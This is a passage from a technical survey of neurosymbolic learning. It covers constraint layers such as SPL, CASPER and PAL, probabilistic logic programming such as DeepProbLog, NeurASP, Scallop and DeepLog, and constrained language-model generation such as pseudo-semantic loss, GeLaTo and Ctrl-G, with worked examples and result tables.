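Ahmed and colleagues used the two-circuit version for the 12×12 Warcraft maps, where the compiled path constraint was very large. The network receives only an image of the terrain. The route can move in four directions, which gives 264 connections between neighboring points, and the network has one output for each. All three methods used the same image network, a ResNet-18, and q was a mixture of two, four or eight components.

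| Method | Whole path correct | Individual connections correct | Path valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 55.0% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| With semantic loss | 59.4% | 97.7% | 61.2% |
| SPL | 78.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

The plain network did better here than the 44.8% it reached in the entropy experiments, so the scores are best compared within the table. SPL also had the most correct outputs on the smaller tasks from the semantic loss experiments, with 37.6% on grid paths and 20.8% on sushi rankings. All of SPL's outputs on these tasks were valid, but more than three in five of its grid paths were still wrong.

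SPL has the lowest Hamming score, which measures accuracy on individual connections, although it finds far more correct paths. As with the sushi rankings, this score doesn't measure validity, and it favors networks that output "false" wherever they are uncertain. A route with one connection missing scores 99.6% but doesn't connect its endpoints, while a valid route that replaces ten connections with ten others scores 92.4%.

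### Twelve class hierarchies

The second large test used twelve datasets in which each example has several labels from a hierarchy. Eight come from functional genomics, two from medical imaging, one from the classification of microalgae and one from text categorization. They have between 56 and 4,130 classes and few training examples. The single-circuit SPL competed with a coherent hierarchical network, the best earlier method, which also guarantees valid outputs. These are the shares of examples with every label correct, averaged over ten runs, for six of the datasets:

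| Dataset | Coherent hierarchical network | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Diatoms (microalgae) | 48.2% | 58.7% |
| ImCLEF07A (medical images) | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| ImCLEF07D (medical images) | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| Enron (text) | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Seq (genomics) | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Spo (genomics) | 2.0% | 1.9% |

SPL did significantly better on eleven of the twelve datasets and about equally well on Spo. A likely reason is that SPL learns which valid combinations of labels tend to occur. Validity itself can't explain the difference, since both methods always obey the hierarchy. Both still score very low on the genomics datasets.

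It is less clear how much the extra copies of the circuit contribute. Ahmed and colleagues report that more copies generally helped on validation data, but on Diatoms the best setting used only two copies of the whole circuit. Their comparison starts at two copies, so it does not include the circuit as compiled.

### Other layers that guarantee constraints

The coherent hierarchical network raises the score of each class to at least the highest score among its subclasses. For example, if cat scores 0.7 and animal scores 0.4, it raises animal to 0.7. Any threshold then gives a set of labels that respects the hierarchy. The adjustment takes little compute even for thousands of classes, but it applies only to hierarchies and gives no joint probability for a set of labels.

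Its successor CCN+ accepts any propositional formula. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes how CCN+ puts the outputs in a fixed order and turns each clause into a rule whose conclusion comes last in that order. For example, "animal or not cat" becomes "if cat, then animal". CCN+ also derives the rules that later outputs imply for earlier ones, so that a valid choice always remains as it adjusts the outputs one by one at prediction time.

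MultiplexNet takes a formula written as alternatives joined by "or", each a simple conjunction, and mixes over outputs that satisfy them. This works well for a rule with few alternatives. The path constraint would need trillions of them, according to Ahmed and colleagues, whereas a circuit can reuse the parts that many paths have in common.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), a newer layer, extends the one-at-a-time approach to outputs with many values and lets the user choose the order. If the most probable value of an output is still allowed, CASPER keeps it. Otherwise it takes the most probable allowed value and shifts just enough probability to make it the most probable overall. For example, if three values have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and only the first is allowed, the result is 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2.

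This procedure always gives a valid assignment, but not necessarily the most probable one. In the cat example, deciding cat first gives "cat and animal". Deciding animal first makes animal false, since its probability is only 0.4, and that forces cat to be false. In the SPL table, the outcome with both false has a probability of 0.310, compared with 0.483 for "cat and animal".

Konathala and colleagues tested their layer on Warcraft maps of two sizes:

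| Method | Cheapest path, 12×12 | Valid, 12×12 | Cheapest path, 30×30 | Valid, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| CCN+ | 74.2% | 100% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER in training only | 57.8% | 60.5% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| CASPER at prediction only | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
| CASPER in both | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit came from enforcing the constraint at prediction time, so a user could add CASPER to a trained network without retraining it. But on the larger maps, only one in eight valid paths was optimal.

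SPL timed out even on the 12×12 maps in this comparison, but the set-up differed from the one in which it had succeeded earlier. Konathala and colleagues described a path by its position at each of 143 steps, allowed it to revisit points, and stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. Ahmed and colleagues used one variable per connection and excluded long paths. The timeout therefore shows how much SPL depends on the encoding but doesn't establish which layer is more accurate. CASPER's compilation can also require too much computation, since in the worst case the amount grows exponentially with a width measure similar to treewidth.

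### Constraints on continuous outputs

All these layers predict discrete values. A position on a map, however, consists of real numbers, and linear inequalities may constrain it to stay out of buildings. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as SPL but replaces the sum Z with an integral over the valid region. No known circuit form for such inequalities has the structure that makes this integral easy to compute, so circuits no longer suffice.

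Their layer, PAL, represents q as a polynomial whose coefficients λ come from the network. The integral of a polynomial is the sum of the integrals of its terms, so

$$Z(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i(x)\, \eta_i$$

Each η is the integral of one term, such as y₁²y₂, over the valid region, and it doesn't depend on the input. To compute these numbers, PAL divides the region into convex pieces, cuts the pieces into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and applies an exact integration rule to each. Like compiling a formula, this is slow but happens only once, before training. The amount of computation rises with the number of dimensions, the complexity of the region and the degree of the polynomial. Kurscheidt and colleagues applied PAL to recorded trajectories from the Stanford Drone Dataset, with buildings and other obstacles marked by hand.

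The layers compare as follows:

| Layer | Constraints it accepts | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent hierarchical network | class hierarchies | adjusted score per class | only hierarchies |
| CCN+ | propositional formulas | adjusted score per output | number of derived rules |
| MultiplexNet | alternatives joined by "or" | distribution over valid outputs | number of alternatives |
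| SPL | propositional formulas | distribution over valid outputs | size of the compiled circuit |
| CASPER | formulas over many-valued outputs | one valid assignment | number of linked outputs |
| PAL | linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" | density over valid points | dimensions and shape of the region |

### Ontologies and synthetic records

In the ontology experiments of Lazzari and colleagues, the single-circuit SPL raised the share of entirely correct predictions, which semantic loss had barely changed. Across four synthetic datasets, that share ranged from 6% to 31% for both the plain network and semantic loss, and from 22% to 50% for SPL. The tests used only three runs per dataset, but SPL led on all four by at least eight percentage points. Semantic loss had already made nearly all predictions consistent, so SPL's further gain probably comes from modeling the labels jointly.

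A wrong rule also does more harm in SPL. If a correct training label breaks the formula, the layer gives it probability 0, which makes the loss infinite, and can never output it. Lazzari and colleagues therefore suggest using semantic loss with a small weight when an ontology may contain mistakes.

A circuit with learned weights can also generate data without a neural classifier. *CircuitSynth* (2026) describes a system that makes synthetic records. An SDD with learned weights on its sums first samples the fields of each record, so combinations that break the schema can't occur. A language model then writes the record as text. The guarantee covers only the sampled fields, so the language model could still describe them incorrectly.

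## The circuit inside a probabilistic logic program

A training loss or an output layer starts from a fixed propositional formula that somebody has to write out variable by variable. This is manageable for a class hierarchy, but awkward for a rule such as "the label is the sum of the two digits", which needs a different formula for every label. In a logic program, the same rule takes one line. Manhaeve and colleagues introduced DeepProbLog in 2018 as an extension of ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language from 2007. For each query, DeepProbLog generates the formula from the program, compiles it into a circuit, and evaluates the circuit on a network's outputs.

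### Facts, rules and possible worlds

A logic program consists of facts and of rules that derive further facts. In ProbLog, a fact can also have a probability, as in this burglar alarm program, adapted from Manhaeve and colleagues:

```
0.1::burglary.      0.5::hears(mary).
0.2::earthquake.    0.4::hears(john).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". X is a variable that stands for any person, so the last rule covers both Mary and John. The two rules for the alarm are alternatives, so together they work like an "or".

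Each probabilistic fact is true or false independently of the others. A choice of true or false for all four facts defines a possible world, and the rules determine everything else in it. For example, the world with a burglary, no earthquake, Mary hearing the alarm and John not hearing it has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. In that world the alarm sounds and Mary calls. A query is a question to the program, such as calls(mary). Its probability is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.

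In a probabilistic logic program, anything the rules can't derive is false. An alarm governed by the rule "the alarm sounds if there is a burglary" therefore can't sound for no reason, so it needs no probability of its own. If the same sentence were only a logical constraint, it would still allow the alarm to sound for no reason.

Programs can describe dependent events even though their facts are independent. For example, Derkinderen and colleagues show how to make an earthquake depend on whether there is a burglary. The program has one fact for an earthquake during a burglary and another for an earthquake without one, and a rule selects the fact that applies.

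### From a query to a probability

ProbLog answers the query calls(mary) in four steps:

1. Grounding replaces variables with names. ProbLog works backward from the query and keeps only what can affect the answer. X becomes mary, and the fact about John drops out, which leaves 8 possible worlds instead of 16.
2. Rewriting turns the remaining rules into a propositional formula. Mary calls if and only if she hears the alarm and there is a burglary or an earthquake.
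3. Compiling turns the formula into an SDD. A burglary and an earthquake can happen together, so the compiler separates the cases: hears(mary) and (burglary or (not burglary and earthquake)).
4. Evaluating the resulting arithmetic circuit gives 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14.

Mary calls in three of the 8 worlds, with probabilities 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which also add up to 0.14.

The second step needs care when rules refer to each other. Suppose town a is reachable if town b is, and b is reachable if a is. Changing each "if" to "if and only if" would allow both towns to be reachable without any road leading to them, each justified only by the other. The program derives neither, so ProbLog must remove such loops before compiling the formula, which can make it much larger.

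### Neural predicates

In ProbLog, every probability is a number in the program. DeepProbLog also allows a network to supply probabilities, through what Manhaeve and colleagues call a neural predicate. It builds on ProbLog's notation for a choice among alternatives:

```
0.4::earthquake(none); 0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe).
```

Exactly one of the three holds. The neural version has a network in place of the numbers:

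```
nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X, Y).
```

Here m_digit names the network, X is an image, and Y is one of the ten digits. When a query involves the digit in a particular image, DeepProbLog runs the network on that image and uses its softmax outputs as the probabilities of the ten digits. The result is an ordinary ProbLog program, so compilation and evaluation work as before. For yes-or-no facts, such as whether two images show the same thing, a single sigmoid output is enough.

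### Two coins and an urn

Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate training with a game. A player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The program receives pictures of the coins but not of the ball. The training data record only whether the player won. From these results, the network must learn to recognize heads and the program must learn the share of red balls.

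Suppose the network gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the current estimate for a red ball is 0.5. One correct circuit for winning is

heads1 or (not heads1 and (heads2 or (not heads2 and red)))

Its value is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.96. As before, the derivative for each fact is the probability of winning if the fact is true minus the probability if it is false:

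| Fact | Current probability | Win if true | Win if false | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin shows heads | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second coin shows heads | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ball is red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The original DeepProbLog computes the same derivatives with the gradient semiring. After each update, it rescales the probabilities of red and blue so that they sum to 1.

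The network learns much more from a lost game than from a won one. A win was already 96% likely and can happen in several ways, so the gradients at the network's scores for heads are only −0.038 for the first coin and −0.008 for the second. A loss is possible only if both coins show tails and the ball is blue, so the correct label for each picture is known. The gradients are then 0.9 and 0.2, exactly as if someone had labeled each coin "tails".

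Manhaeve and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on a harder game with one coin and two urns, in which networks also had to classify the colors of the balls. After five passes over 256 games, DeepProbLog predicted all 64 test games correctly. Both networks classified their inputs correctly, and the learned probabilities matched those in the training data.

### MNIST addition as a program

MNIST addition takes one more line than the digit predicate itself:

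```
sum(A, B, S) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), S is M + N.
```

The program treats each training example, two images and their sum, as a query that should have probability 1. Grounding keeps the formula small by working backward from the query. Derkinderen and colleagues count 1,900 combinations of two digits and a possible sum, but only five remain when the sum is 4.

Maene and colleagues explain the circuit with a version in which images A and B each show only 0 or 1:

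```
 sum = 0          sum = 1          sum = 2
    |                |                |
    |                +                |
    |              /   \              |
    ×             ×     ×             ×
   / \           / \   / \           / \
 A=0 B=0      A=0 B=1 A=1 B=0      A=1 B=1
```

Each leaf appears twice in the drawing but is a single node, so the circuit has four leaves, four products and one sum. If the network gives A = 0 a probability of 0.8 and B = 0 a probability of 0.3, the outputs are:

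| Sum | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |

One upward pass through the circuit computes all three outputs. No two pairs of digits can occur together, so the sum node in the middle is already deterministic. With all ten digits, the circuit has 100 products and 19 outputs.

The original DeepProbLog instead builds a separate circuit for each query. In an extended account of the language, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) replace the images in a query with placeholders, so that all image pairs with the same sum share one circuit. They then compile only 19 circuits, once each, and reuse them with new network outputs.

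### How the label of the sum reaches the digits

As with any other circuit, training backpropagates the derivatives at the leaves into the network. The same network classifies both images, so their gradient contributions are summed.

Suppose the pair above has the label 1. The derivative for A = 0 is 0.7, the probability that B is 1, and the derivative for A = 1 is 0.3, the probability that B is 0. The training signal for one image therefore depends on the network's output for the other. Given the label, the probability of A = 0 and B = 1 is 0.56/0.62 = 0.903, which becomes the target for both outputs:

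| Output | Current probability | Target | Gradient at the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.8 | 0.903 | −0.103 |
| A = 1 | 0.2 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| B = 0 | 0.3 | 0.097 | 0.203 |
| B = 1 | 0.7 | 0.903 | −0.203 |

The network was less certain about B, so B gets the larger correction.

With ten digits, most sums give an untrained network a target spread over several digits. The exceptions are the extreme sums: a pair labeled 0 must show two zeros, and a pair labeled 18 must show two nines. Each makes up about one pair in a hundred, so a large training set contains a few hundred of each. Once the network recognizes zeros, it can learn ones from pairs labeled 1 in which one image is clearly a zero, and larger digits can follow in the same way. On tasks without such unambiguous examples, the network may learn the wrong digits.

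### The original results

In the 2018 experiments, the baseline was a convolutional network that received both images together and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned much faster and reached a higher F1 score within a few thousand training steps. A second baseline, which applied the same convolutional layers to each image separately, did better than the first but worse than DeepProbLog.

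In their 2019 experiments, Manhaeve and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and used a baseline that processes the images separately before combining them. The two tasks use the same number of images in each column, and a pair of two-digit numbers takes four images.

| Task and method | 60,000 images | 6,000 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, baseline | 93.5% | 78.3% | 23.6% |
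| One-digit numbers, DeepProbLog | 97.2% | 92.2% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit numbers, baseline | 60.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Two-digit numbers, DeepProbLog | 95.2% | 87.2% | 72.7% |

The advantage is largest when data are scarce. The baseline has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog only has to learn ten digits because the program already contains the rule for addition. The comparison therefore shows how much the rule helps, not that one kind of network learns better than the other. The 67.2% figure is also unreliable because accuracy varied by about 25 percentage points between runs.

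A network trained on one-digit sums reached 93.4% accuracy in the two-digit program without further training. This is close to the accuracy expected from its single-digit errors, because if it gets both digits right 97.2% of the time, it should get four right about 94.5% of the time.

### Noise, sorting and poker

A program can also describe how its training data went wrong. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random sums and added a fact with a learnable probability ε that a label is random. The probability of a label z then becomes

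$$P(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{19} + (1-\varepsilon)\, P(\text{the digits sum to } z)$$

Suppose ε is 0.6 and the digit network gives the labeled sum a probability of 0.0001. The random-label term is 0.032 and the other term is 0.00004, so the label is almost certainly random and barely affects the digit network. Without the random-label term, the label would produce a large, misleading gradient.

| Share of random labels | Baseline | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with noise in the program | Learned ε |
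|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 0.000 |
| 40% | 82.5% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 0.415 |
| 60% | 52.7% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 0.618 |
| 80% | 8.8% | 46.4% | 73.2% | 0.803 |

In other experiments, a network had to learn a missing part of an algorithm. One program contained bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighboring numbers, but not the rule for when to swap them. The network learned this rule from examples of unsorted and sorted lists. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 perfectly. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, did equally well after training on lists of two or three numbers, but its accuracy on lists of 64 fell to 21% after training on lists of four.

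Training was less reliable in a simplified poker game, in which DeepProbLog had to recognize four visible cards and learn the distribution of a fifth, hidden one. Six of ten runs recovered the distribution to within about half a percentage point. The other four failed because the network confused card types, for example by swapping queens and aces.

### NeurASP: listing solutions instead of compiling

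NeurASP keeps neural predicates but replaces ProbLog with answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to search problems. A rule can offer a choice, such as exactly one digit per Sudoku cell, and constraints then eliminate candidate solutions. Those that remain are called answer sets. The language also supports counting, optimization, and default rules with exceptions, all of which are hard to express in plain propositional logic.

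In ProbLog, the truth values of the probabilistic facts determine all other truth values, whereas in answer set programming they may allow several solutions, called answer sets. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) divides the probability equally among them. If one combination of network outputs has probability 0.6 and allows two answer sets, each gets 0.3.

NeurASP uses the solver clingo to list every answer set that agrees with the training label, then adds up their probabilities without building a circuit. For two digits that sum to 1, two of the 100 answer sets agree. On MNIST addition, NeurASP was almost exactly as accurate as DeepProbLog after the same number of steps, and it took less time because DeepProbLog built a new SDD for every example in this comparison. This speed advantage is unlikely to last on larger problems, because the solver has to list every solution separately, while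 a circuit can share work between them, as in column-by-column addition. Yang and colleagues describe their software as a prototype that does not scale well because it relies on enumeration.

They also used the rules to correct a network after training. A network trained on 15 images of Sudoku boards read 15% of test boards without a mistake. Excluding readings with a repeated digit in a row, column or box raised this to 49%, and requiring the board to have a solution raised it to 71%. With 25 training boards, the network made no mistakes even without the rules.

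For training, they returned to the 4×4 grid paths from the semantic loss experiments. Their plain network found 22.4% of the shortest paths, far more than the 5.6% in those experiments, so the results are best compared with one another:

| Rules used in training | Correct paths | Paths that avoid removed connections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 32.9% |
| No branches or loose ends | 28.9% | 36.3% |
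| Also connected and as short as possible | 40.1% | 45.7% |
| Also no removed connections | 22.7% | 70.5% |

Adding the last rule cancelled nearly all the gain, even though the rule is correct and relevant, so more knowledge in the program doesn't always produce a better network. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule is hard to generalize because the removed connections differ from one example to the next.

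### Scallop: keeping only the most probable proofs

Scallop, a language by Li, Huang and Naik, attaches a tag to every fact and computes new tags as the rules derive new facts. According to *Scallop* (2023), a user can switch between ordinary, probabilistic and differentiable reasoning by changing the kind of tag and the operations on it. This resembles evaluating a circuit over a semiring, except that the calculation happens while the program runs.

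One kind of tag contains proofs. A proof is a set of facts that is sufficient to derive the result, and a result may have an enormous number of them. Scallop can keep only the k most probable proofs at each step and discard the others. The coin game has three proofs of a win, one for each fact that is sufficient on its own:

| k | Proofs kept | Probability of a win | Derivative, first coin | Derivative, second coin | Derivative, red ball |
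|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first coin | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | first coin, red ball | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | all | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In a program without negation, discarding proofs can only lower the probability. The value for k = 2 is close to the exact one, but the second coin gets no gradient because it appears only in the discarded proof. The approximation works best when a few proofs have most of the probability, as they do once a network has become confident. It is much cruder at the start of training. For example, ten pairs of digits sum to 9, and an untrained network gives them nearly equal probabilities. With k = 3, tiny differences determine which three pairs the training step reinforces.

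### SLASH and DeepSeaProbLog: other kinds of predicates

SLASH, from Arseny Skryagin and colleagues, also uses answer set programming, but its predicates can be probabilistic circuits as well as neural networks. In digit recognition, a probabilistic circuit can represent the joint distribution of images and digits. If part of an image is missing, the circuit can sum over the possible values of the missing pixels and still give the probability of each digit. An ordinary classifier only gives these probabilities for a complete image.

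DeepSeaProbLog, from Lennert De Smet and colleagues, adds continuous variables. If a network predicts a temperature as a normal distribution with a mean of 21 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the condition "above 20 degrees" has a probability of 0.69, which can serve as the weight of a leaf. Multiplying weights can give the wrong result when two conditions concern the same variable. "Above 25 degrees" has a probability of 0.023. Anything above 25 is also above 20, so the probability of both conditions together is also 0.023, but multiplying the two weights gives 0.016. DeepSeaProbLog gets the correct probability by integrating over the temperature, and it estimates the integral by sampling.

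*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) describes two more related systems. DeepStochLog replaces possible worlds with a grammar whose rules have probabilities. DeepSoftLog lets the terms of a program be embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words or objects.

### DeepLog: one backend for many languages

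Each of these systems has its own language and software, which makes comparisons difficult. If one is more accurate than another, the cause may be its logic, its approximation or its code. DeepLog, from the group at KU Leuven that developed DeepProbLog, is an attempt to give such systems a common backend. Users can keep writing in the language they prefer. Each system translates its programs into DeepLog's intermediate language, and DeepLog runs the result as circuits.

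Formulas in the intermediate language state which kind of value each part has. For "burglary or earthquake", Derkinderen and colleagues write, in slightly shortened form,

$$\sum_{B}\sum_{E}\,(b[B]_{\mathbb{B}} \lor_{\mathbb{B}} e[E]_{\mathbb{B}})_{\mathbb{P}} \times_{\mathbb{P}} b[B]_{\mathbb{P}} \times_{\mathbb{P}} e[E]_{\mathbb{P}}$$

B and E range over true and false. The subscript 𝔹 marks truth values and ℙ marks probabilities. The ℙ after the bracket converts true to 1 and false to 0, so the formula adds up the probabilities of the cases in which the "or" holds. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.01 for B and E, the result is 0.007 + 0.693 + 0.003 = 0.703. Replacing 𝔹 with a fuzzy logic changes only the meaning of "or" in the formula.

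Evaluating the formula literally means going through every combination of truth values. Knowledge compilation turns it into the circuit b + (1 − b) × e, which again gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703. DeepLog uses an SDD compiler for this step and runs the circuit as a PyTorch module on the same graphics processor as the network. It can't yet detect automatically which formulas can be simplified this way, so a developer has to specify when to compile.

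Derkinderen and colleagues used DeepLog to compare two ways of using a rule, with the rest of the software unchanged. As in DeepProbLog, the circuit can be part of the architecture and compute the sum from the digits. It can also be part of the loss, as in semantic loss, in which case the network has to predict the sum itself. These are the median accuracies on MNIST addition:

| Digits per number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
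|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit in the architecture | 97.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| Circuit in the loss | 97.3% | 83.7% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Network without a circuit | 97.5% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 0% |

The first column shows that a good network without any rule now adds single digits almost as accurately as one with a circuit, which puts the 2018 results in perspective. The difference appears with longer numbers, where a network with the circuit in its architecture still only has to recognize digits. Otherwise it also has to learn addition, from fewer and fewer examples of each sum. The same pattern held for judging whether small Sudoku boards are valid, where average precision was 99.7% with the circuit in the architecture and 52.7% with it in the loss or with no circuit at all. Derkinderen and colleagues present the experiments mainly as a demonstration and did not tune the weight of the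 added loss, so a tuned loss might do somewhat better.

The software became public in 2026. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) describes PyTorch modules that record what their inputs and outputs mean, for example that a number is the probability of class A. When a user connects two modules, DeepLog checks that they fit together and inserts any needed conversions. To add semantic loss to an existing classifier, a user loads the constraint from a file in a standard CNF format and adds the negative logarithm of the module's output to the classifier's loss.

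Developers of other languages can use DeepLog in place of their own evaluation code. Their solver calls the corresponding DeepLog module whenever it needs an "and", an "or" or a neural predicate. Manhaeve and colleagues demonstrate this with logic tensor networks, a fuzzy system in which they define the equality of two objects as e^(−d), where d is the distance between their embeddings. They also name NeurASP as a language that could use DeepLog, but the published comparisons cover only DeepProbLog, logic in the loss and several fuzzy logics.

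## Constraining text generated token by token

A language model writes a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on all the tokens before it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The circuits described so far need one fixed weight per leaf, but a language model's probability for a token depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is "walk" with probability 0.4 or "sing" with probability 0.6. After "walk", the second token is "home" or "softly" with probability 0.5 each. After "sing", it is "home" with probability 0.1 or "softly" with probability 0.9. The leaf "the second token is home" would need the weight 0.5 after "walk" and 0.1 after "sing". Its overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, but using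 0.26 as the fixed weight gives "walk home" a probability of 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.104 instead of the correct 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In longer texts, even the overall probability of one token is infeasible to compute, because it is a sum over every sequence that could come before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about 10^89 sequences can precede the twentieth token. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that computing the probability of even a single literal is #P-hard for such models, so a small circuit for the rule doesn't help by itself.

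### Pseudo-semantic loss

Ahmed and colleagues keep semantic loss but apply it to an approximation of the model around one text at a time. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model generates a text y.
2. At each position, the program tries every possible token while leaving the rest of y unchanged, and the model computes the probability of each resulting text.
3. Dividing by the total for that position gives the probability of each token given all the others, both earlier and later.
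4. The program uses these probabilities as the leaf weights of the constraint circuit, as if the positions were independent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the circuit's output.

Suppose the text must end with "home" and the model generates "sing softly". The texts "walk softly" and "sing softly" have probabilities 0.20 and 0.54, so the weights for the first token are 0.27 for "walk" and 0.73 for "sing". The weights for the second token are 0.1 for "home" and 0.9 for "softly". The circuit returns 0.1, and the loss is 2.30. If the model generates "walk home" instead, the circuit returns 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaged over many generated texts, the circuit's output is 0.26, which is the exact probability that the text ends with "home", but only because this rule concerns a single token. When a rule connects several tokens, the average is an approximation.

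The second step takes a lot of computation. A 9×9 Sudoku grid, for example, has 81 × 9 = 729 variants. The approximation also covers only a small neighborhood. Ahmed and colleagues measured an entropy of 81 bits for the language model GPT-2 and 35 bits for the approximation.

They tested the loss on Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries and on the 12×12 Warcraft maps:

| Network | Sudoku solved | Cheapest path found | Path valid |
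|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 16.8% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Independent outputs, semantic loss | 22.1% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| One output at a time | 22.4% | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| One output at a time, pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2% | 66.0% | 79.0% |

On the maps, most of the gain in validity came from generating the path step by step, and the loss added only 2.4 points. The semantic probabilistic layer had done better on both measures.

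The third test was to make GPT-2 less toxic. The rule banned a list of slurs and swear words, and the researchers added the loss to an existing method that trains the model on its own nontoxic texts. They then generated 25 continuations for each of almost 100,000 prompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 34.1% for plain GPT-2, 14.1% for the existing method and 9.8% with the loss added. Blocking the listed words in plain GPT-2 reduced the share only to 27.9%, so training with the loss probably discouraged toxic language beyond the list. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 25.9 to 28.1.

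Like semantic loss, this method doesn't guarantee that the trained model's output will satisfy the constraint. Later work applies the same local approximation during generation. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) conditions the approximation on the constraint, draws new texts from it, and resamples them using weights that correct for the approximation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) replaces the logical constraint with a classifier for an attribute of the text, and uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how likely texts similar to a generated one are to have that attribute.

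### Reweighting the next token

A different approach leaves the language model as it is and adjusts its probabilities at each step. For a constraint α, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times p(\alpha \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$$

where x with the subscript <t is the text so far. The language model supplies the first factor. The second is the chance that the finished text will satisfy α if x_t comes next. Computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible continuations.

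GeLaTo, the system in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023), estimates the second factor with a simpler model, a hidden Markov model (HMM). In an HMM, each position has a hidden state that depends only on the previous one, and each token depends only on the hidden state at its position. An HMM is a probabilistic circuit, with sums over the hidden states and products that join each token to the rest of the text. The researchers train the HMM on texts generated by the language model so that it resembles that model. This training involves no constraint, so one HMM can serve for many constraints.

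Suppose the HMM for the two-token example has two hidden states, "movement" and "sound". The next token is "home" with probability 0.5 from "movement" and 0.1 from "sound". After "walk", the HMM gives "movement" a probability of 0.75, and after "sing" 0.25. The first step then goes as follows:

1. After "walk", the chance of "home" is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. After "sing", it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2.
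2. Multiplying by the language model's probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "walk" and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "sing".
3. Dividing by the total, 0.28, gives 0.571 and 0.429.

At the second step, "softly" would break the rule, so its second factor is 0 and "home" follows whichever word came first. For the same reason, every finished text satisfies the constraint, however poorly the HMM approximates the language model. The distribution over valid texts is only approximate, though. Among valid texts, "walk home" has a probability of 0.2/0.26 = 0.769 under the language model but 0.571 under this method, because the HMM's estimates of the chances of "home" are 0.4 and 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5 and 0.1.

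### Multiplying the HMM by an automaton

GeLaTo had an algorithm for only one kind of rule, that certain keywords must appear. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces its successor, Ctrl-G, which accepts any rule expressed as a deterministic finite automaton. An automaton processes a text token by token and tracks its progress in a state. For the rule that "gets cold" must appear, three states are enough: the phrase hasn't started, the last token was "gets", or the phrase has appeared. A text is valid if the automaton ends in an accepting state, here the third.

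The hidden state z summarizes the past for the HMM, and the automaton state s summarizes it for the rule. The chance of success depends only on this pair and the position, so Ctrl-G computes it backward from the end of the text:

$$V_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{s'} V_{t+1}(z', s') \sum_{x:\, s \to s'} p(x \mid z')$$

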